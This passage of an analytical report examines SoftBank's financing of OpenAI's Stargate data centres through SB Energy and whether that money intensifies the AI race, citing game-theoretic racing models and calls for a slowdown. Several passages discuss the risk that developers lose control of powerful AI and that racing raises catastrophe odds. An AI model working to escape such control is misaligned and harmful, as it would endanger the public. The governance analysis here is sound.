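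SoftBank could not easily have made the same promise. In 2025 the rating agency S&P rated SoftBank BB+, one step below investment grade, and many large lenders such as insurers prefer or need investment-grade debt. SB Energy has also borrowed below investment grade, raising $999 million for Cosmos in high-yield notes, or junk bonds, even though a tenant had leased the whole building, according to its lawyers at Milbank (2026). Kotak Neo's *SB Energy Files For US IPO, Eyes Nasdaq Listing* reports that SB Energy's co-chief executive, Rich Hossfeld, said Nvidia's involvement could give the company access to investment-grade financing.

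In January 2025, SoftBank was supposed to handle Stargate's financing, but the largest credit commitment to the Ohio project came from the chipmaker Nvidia. If Nvidia does not use its option to guarantee the second half, OpenAI has to find another guarantor, according to SiliconANGLE, and SB Energy can end its leases if the required support doesn't arrive on time.

Nvidia's guarantee also leaves SoftBank with much of the construction risk. It takes effect as each lease begins, so it does not cover a building that SB Energy never finishes. The projects need equity before then, and in August the sources for the Reuters report expected it to come from SoftBank and from SB Energy's planned initial public offering (IPO). SB Energy filed for the IPO in September, hoping to raise $5 billion to $7 billion, but it may now wait until 2027, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting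 Until December or Later for an IPO*.

### If OpenAI's value fell

SoftBank is an investor in OpenAI and, through SB Energy, its landlord. One of SoftBank's loans can require it to put up more cash if OpenAI's shares fall far enough. To win OpenAI as the main tenant in Milam County, SB Energy gave it warrants, which are rights to buy shares on set terms, so OpenAI also has a financial interest in its landlord. The warrants were worth $5.5 billion by June 2026, according to w.media's *SoftBank's AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq*. SB Energy will treat their cost as a discount on the rent.

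The same dollar can pass through several companies. SoftBank borrows to buy OpenAI shares, OpenAI uses some of the money to rent computers, and part of the rent may eventually go to a company that SoftBank controls. This isn't improper, and OpenAI also pays the rent with money from outside customers who use ChatGPT. The danger is that all these payments could shrink at the same time.

SoftBank has bought $30 billion of OpenAI shares since March 2026. If it borrowed all the money and nothing else changed, its net debt would rise from 17% of its holdings to about 24%. If investors then halved their valuation of OpenAI from the one SoftBank used in September, the ratio would rise to about 29%, above SoftBank's normal limit of 25%. SoftBank would have to sell assets or cut back on new investments, and it would have to weigh SB Energy's unfinished buildings against its other uses of cash.

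Meanwhile OpenAI would find it harder to raise money for rent. SB Energy warns investors that it depends heavily on OpenAI and that OpenAI's financial troubles could seriously harm it, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion*. New lenders would ask for higher interest or more guarantees, and SB Energy's shares would sell for less. OpenAI can also leave some leases if SB Energy misses agreed milestones, and it would have more reason to do so.

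Work on nearly finished buildings would probably continue, because another AI company could rent them. Later phases in Ohio are at much greater risk, since SB Energy has barely started on them. Oracle's sites would also suffer because they have the same tenant, but Oracle has a large software business to fall back on and does not own a large part of OpenAI.

### The $3.7 billion loss on power equipment

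SoftBank has already lost money by moving too fast. In November 2026 it recorded a loss of ¥597.2 billion (about $3.7 billion) after changing its plans to buy power-generation equipment for American data centres. About ¥457 billion of this was advance payments it could not recover, and the rest came from changing and settling contracts, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Books $3.73 Billion Loss on U.S. Power Generation Equipment* (2026). Yoshimitsu Goto, the chief financial officer, said SoftBank had rushed to secure equipment that was in short supply, as Dow Jones reported in Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026).

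SB Energy maintains that it can still get turbines in time for its projects, so the loss doesn't prove that any site will be late. It does show that SoftBank tries to save time by paying early for scarce equipment and accepting that some of the money may be wasted. When factories can make only so many turbines, though, reserving one may speed up SoftBank's projects only by delaying another developer's.

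### Next to the big technology companies

In 2025 Haydn Belfield, an AI-governance researcher, compared Stargate with the $80 billion that Microsoft planned to spend on AI data centres in a single financial year. Stargate's $500 billion over four years would have averaged $125 billion a year, more than Microsoft but on a similar scale. By early 2026 four big technology companies were together on course to spend around $650 billion a year, far more than Stargate's average, mostly on data centres and chips. Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion that year, Alphabet (Google's parent) $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Microsoft was spending at a rate of about $145 billion a year.

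SB Energy expects to spend about $176 billion over roughly six years, or $29 billion a year, which is less than 5% of the four companies' total. The comparison is a little unfair because SB Energy's figure leaves out chips. Nvidia puts the full cost of a gigawatt at $50 billion to $60 billion, so the 8 GW in Ohio would cost $400 billion to $480 billion. Spread over six years, that would be perhaps 10% to 12% of the four companies' current spending. Others would have to pay most of that cost.

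SoftBank's construction projects have therefore added almost nothing so far to the computing power available to AI developers. The Ohio campus could matter a great deal around 2030, because if SB Energy delivers all 8 GW, it will have almost ten times the IT power now running at Abilene. But OpenAI had already found other developers for about 6 GW at the Oracle sites, and without SoftBank it would probably have looked for more. SoftBank's most likely contribution is to build a larger campus somewhat sooner than those developers would have attempted, and even that depends on gas plants that nobody has financed yet.

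SoftBank's purchases of OpenAI shares have probably done more for construction so far. Oracle and its partners build because OpenAI has promised to pay them, and OpenAI can make such promises partly because investors keep funding it. SoftBank's $64.6 billion is about twice the estimated capital cost of Abilene. OpenAI also spends on salaries, research and running ChatGPT, so only part of the money reached data centres, but some of it has very likely helped to pay for computers at sites where SoftBank has no formal role.

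## Does SoftBank's money intensify the AI race?

SoftBank's stated mission is to bring about artificial superintelligence (ASI). When it agreed to the 2025 investment, it called OpenAI the partner closest to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It also said that "massive computing power is essential" to AGI and ASI, and gave this as the reason for Stargate.

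The claim that every serious developer needs a lot of compute is weaker than the scale thesis, the view that whoever has the most compute will lead. The weaker claim could be true even if the biggest buyer gains no lasting advantage. In that case a developer can stop buying once it has enough, whereas under the scale thesis it needs to keep buying as long as a rival has more.

Son's remarks favour building without limit. In June 2026 he told shareholders that calling AI a bubble was "blasphemy against AI", according to AsiaOne's *Talk of a bubble is 'blasphemy against AI', says SoftBank's Son* (2026). He plans to run SoftBank into his seventies to bring about ASI, which he defines as 10,000 times smarter than a human. In October he repeated a forecast that AI and machines that learn will make up at least 20% of the world economy by 2040, or about $46 trillion, according to 卜's *一向力挺AI的孙正义突然警告：超级智能可能“极其危险”*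 (2026).

Son rarely talks about safety, but he did in the same October speech in Kyoto. He said that superintelligence in the wrong hands could become "super dangerous" and that countries had to build trust to control it. Constantin (2026) observed in *Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands could be "super dangerous"* that SoftBank's spending had not slowed.

nextbigwhat's *Masayoshi Son* (2026), a summary of a video interview, has him arguing that AI should go faster. In this account, "good" AI agents and rules like those for cars would deal with cyberattacks and misbehaving AI. The summary is a weak source. It also credits Son with remarks about Chamberlain, a garage-door company that belongs to the American investment firm Blackstone, so it may mix up two speakers. If it is accurate, Son is mainly worried about who controls AI. Many safety researchers have a different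 worry, that developers could lose control of a system even with good intentions, and building faster leaves less time to find out whether they will.

### Does the biggest builder lead?

Google's experience supports the view that more compute helps produce better models. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the company's previous trend, and Google DeepMind credited more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This is one company's explanation of one model, and it doesn't separate the effect of compute from that of organisational investment.

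Anthropic's position is harder to square with a special advantage from SoftBank's money. SoftBank is not one of its major backers, yet its Claude Fable 5.2 roughly ties OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks. On tasks from Epoch AI's own work, graded by hand, Claude scored 17 points higher, as Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). If SoftBank's money could buy something that other investors' money couldn't, OpenAI should be ahead by now. (It is an early test, because SoftBank paid almost half of the money in 2026 and its large data centres are not running yet.)

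We can learn much less about compute itself from the tie, because Anthropic also has a great deal of it, mostly rented from its shareholders Amazon and Google. To learn how much compute matters, we would have to compare Anthropic with a similar developer that had far less.

The nearest thing to that comparison comes from China, where American export controls restrict access to the best chips. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the leading closed models. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind, although Amazon is one of the largest builders of data centres in the world. This shows that owning data centres is not enough to produce the best downloadable model. It doesn't show that Ergo had more compute than Kimi, because most of Amazon's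 spending serves its cloud customers.

A lead based on compute may also fade. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) models how far a big spender can stay ahead of a developer with a small budget. Each extra dollar of compute improves a model less than the one before, so even a very large difference in investment eventually leaves only a modest gap in capability. This result assumes that today's methods continue, and it could understate the value of a temporary lead, particularly if a developer can use its best model to speed up its own research.

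The evidence so far therefore fits the weaker claim better than the scale thesis. But a developer that believes the scale thesis will try to match its rivals' spending whether or not the thesis is true. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), one of the few governance papers to name Stargate, criticises it on these grounds. It argues that companies and governments build power plants and data centres on the basis of uncertain predictions about AGI, and justify the construction by the need to keep up in the race.

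### Speed against care

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of why a race might be dangerous. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins, so being careful slows a team down. The probability that the winner's AI succeeds equals the winning team's safety level, and if it doesn't succeed, it causes a disaster. A safety level of 0.7, for example, means a 30% chance of disaster.

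The model also includes "enmity", or how much a team minds losing to a rival. It ranges from 0, where a team is just as happy for a rival to succeed, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model assumes a Nash equilibrium, in which each team picks the safety level that suits it best given what the others choose.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by choosing just under 0.2, and it would prefer the resulting chance of success, almost 20%, to losing. To prevent this, the leader has to reduce its safety level to 0.3, so that the second team could catch up only by abandoning safety altogether. The more capable team then wins, but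 the chance of disaster is 70%. With a lead of 0.6, it would be 40%.

Extra teams raise the chance of disaster here because the top two are likely to be closer together. With enmity at 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% for two teams and 75% for three. The model is useful for showing that the size of the lead matters, but these percentages are not forecasts because nothing in it is based on a measurement of how dangerous AI really is.

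In this model, SoftBank's money makes the race less dangerous if it puts OpenAI clearly ahead, and more dangerous if it keeps OpenAI level with a rival that would otherwise have pulled away. OpenAI and Anthropic are now roughly tied, which is close to the worst case. If OpenAI would have fallen behind without SoftBank, the investment has made the race more dangerous by keeping Anthropic from pulling ahead. If OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, SoftBank has made little difference to the gap or the danger.

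*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a model closer to SoftBank's case. Developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety, and someone can subsidise compute for one of them. A very large subsidy makes a disaster unlikely, because the rivals can barely compete and the favoured developer can put more compute into safety. A smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely if better systems are much harder to make safe, since the extra compute then improves performance faster than safety.

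SoftBank's investment is much too small to put OpenAI's rivals out of the race. Its $64.6 billion over two years is about a tenth of what the four big technology companies were on course to spend in 2026 alone. SoftBank received shares in return, so the investment is not a pure subsidy. OpenAI gained only to the extent that SoftBank offered more money or better terms than the next investor would have.

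*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a small piece of evidence on the other side. It links unsafe choices to a player's position in a short game. Money that stops a developer from falling behind might therefore make that developer more careful, though it could put its rivals under more pressure. The result came from exploring the data, not from testing a prediction made in advance, and a short game is very different from a company with thousands of employees.

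### Less time for safety research

*Racing to the Precipice* does not model time, but critics of racing often worry most about it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which AI is safe only while safety research stays ahead of capability. Racing gives researchers less time to study each generation of systems before the next. It also encourages developers to move people and AI labour from safety to capabilities.

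One reply is that safety research needs compute too, so more data centres could help it. Whether they do depends on how developers divide the capacity. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence, but Fortune reported the next year that OpenAI had never delivered it. When Stargate was announced, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Stargate AI-1* (2025) that he expected safety to get far less than 20% of the new compute.

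*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives rough estimates of how racing affects the risk of catastrophe. In its scenario, three developers start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and race towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing gets them there in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on how much compute they devote to research would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%.

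The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model adds an explanation for the speed. Competition for the commercial prize accounts for about two-thirds of the difference in risk, and the rest arises because each developer bears only part of the danger it creates.

Extra compute has a smaller effect in this model, because quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. In Gan's formula, 10% more compute shortens the 18 months by about two weeks, and doubling compute shortens them by a little over three and a half months. If SoftBank's money gave OpenAI somewhat more compute than it would otherwise have had, the direct effect on timing would be small. The effect would be larger if the money kept another strong competitor in the race, because each competitor races harder when there are more of them.

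Gan's calculation also leaves out the benefits to people outside the AI companies. Son expects AI and robots to lengthen lives and bring individual teaching to anyone with a phone, according to nextbigwhat. Someone who would die waiting for a treatment has a strong interest in getting it sooner. But the calculation leaves out the harm to people outside the companies too, and a catastrophe would also destroy the benefits Son expects.

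### Debt and the cost of waiting

Competition doesn't always produce a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that both lose all future profits if either causes a disaster. Both firms race when the risk is low enough. When it is high enough, the leading firm can gain by pausing until safety research or its rival catches up, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate risk levels, either outcome is possible. Firms that care more about distant profits are more likely to pause.

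SoftBank's way of investing could intensify the AI race, because debts and leases make waiting expensive. A company with fixed payments as large as OpenAI's future rent to SB Energy needs revenue soon, and a better model is one way to get it.

But OpenAI could slow its research without leaving data centres idle, by using the same computers to serve customers, who would help pay the rent. Those customers might switch to a competitor with a better model, though, so it is much easier for OpenAI to slow down if the others do too.

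OpenAI's leaders said as much while SoftBank was one of the company's largest shareholders. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, Fortune (2026) reported. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) said the obstacle was that no developer could risk slowing down alone. Pachocki has since written, as quoted in Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026), that no lab has solved the safety problems well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

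In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development, and Altman and Musk agreed, according to CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026). Euronews' *SoftBank shares plunge as calls grow to slow AI development* (2026) linked that month's fall in SoftBank's shares to these calls, although their effect is hard to separate from that of Altman's decision not to list OpenAI in 2026. SoftBank has a strong financial reason to dislike a slowdown but limited power to prevent one, because it owns 13% of OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors.

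### Would someone else have paid?

Mowshowitz doubted from the start that Stargate changed much. He called it a lot of money if the spending would not otherwise have happened, but "not a sea change", because investment on this scale was "already very much projected". Like Belfield, he compared it with Microsoft's spending, but he noted that Microsoft's data centres served many customers, while Stargate was for OpenAI alone.

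Mowshowitz also gave a reason to think that Son made some difference. At the announcement, Son told President Trump that he had promised $100 billion, that Trump had told him to go for $200 billion, and that he had come back with $500 billion. Mowshowitz thought Trump's encouragement had plausibly created a lot of investment. The general build-up was already under way, but Son's ambition may have raised the target, which is not the same as the money spent.

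There is also a safety argument for building early, based on "compute overhang", a stock of computing power much larger than current AI methods can use well. If researchers then found a better method, they could run it on all those computers at once, and AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to respond. In 2023 OpenAI used this idea to argue that developing AGI sooner could be safer, because progress would be more gradual while compute was scarce.

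A year later, news came out that Altman wanted to raise trillions of dollars for chip factories. Critics objected that he was undermining OpenAI's own argument, because if a shortage of chips keeps progress gradual, making chips plentiful removes that protection. The objection applies equally to SoftBank's plans in Ohio.

Defenders reply that an overhang means idle chips, whereas OpenAI would use new ones immediately and learn from each step. Chips designed for today's models might also not suit a very different method. These points are only partly reassuring, because a data centre that now serves ChatGPT could later switch to a better method, and the more computers it has, the bigger the jump in capability could be.

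### Is it worth winning?

All these arguments assume that developers want to finish first. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, questions whether they should want to. She imagines cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. The cities are racing, but that doesn't prove that racing is good for them. Similarly, a developer that finishes first still loses if it can't control the AI it has built.

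The usual reply is that China would continue if American companies stopped. This is a serious point because Kimi is three months behind, so even a short American pause could give up the lead. Son's fear of superintelligence in the wrong hands could also be a reason to hurry, although in Kyoto it led him to ask countries to cooperate. Grace's point still holds, because a rival's haste does not make one's own system safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race between the United States and China would encourage secrecy and make it harder to cooperate on safety research.

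Most of this criticism is about the whole industry and would apply even if SoftBank had never invested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that any company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025) likewise blames a general, market-driven push for dominance.

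*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) names SoftBank as part of the Stargate consortium, but the risk it raises is that such projects concentrate computing power in a few companies. SoftBank's money may reduce that concentration by helping OpenAI compete with Google and the other technology giants. In the racing models, however, adding a strong competitor usually makes the race more dangerous.
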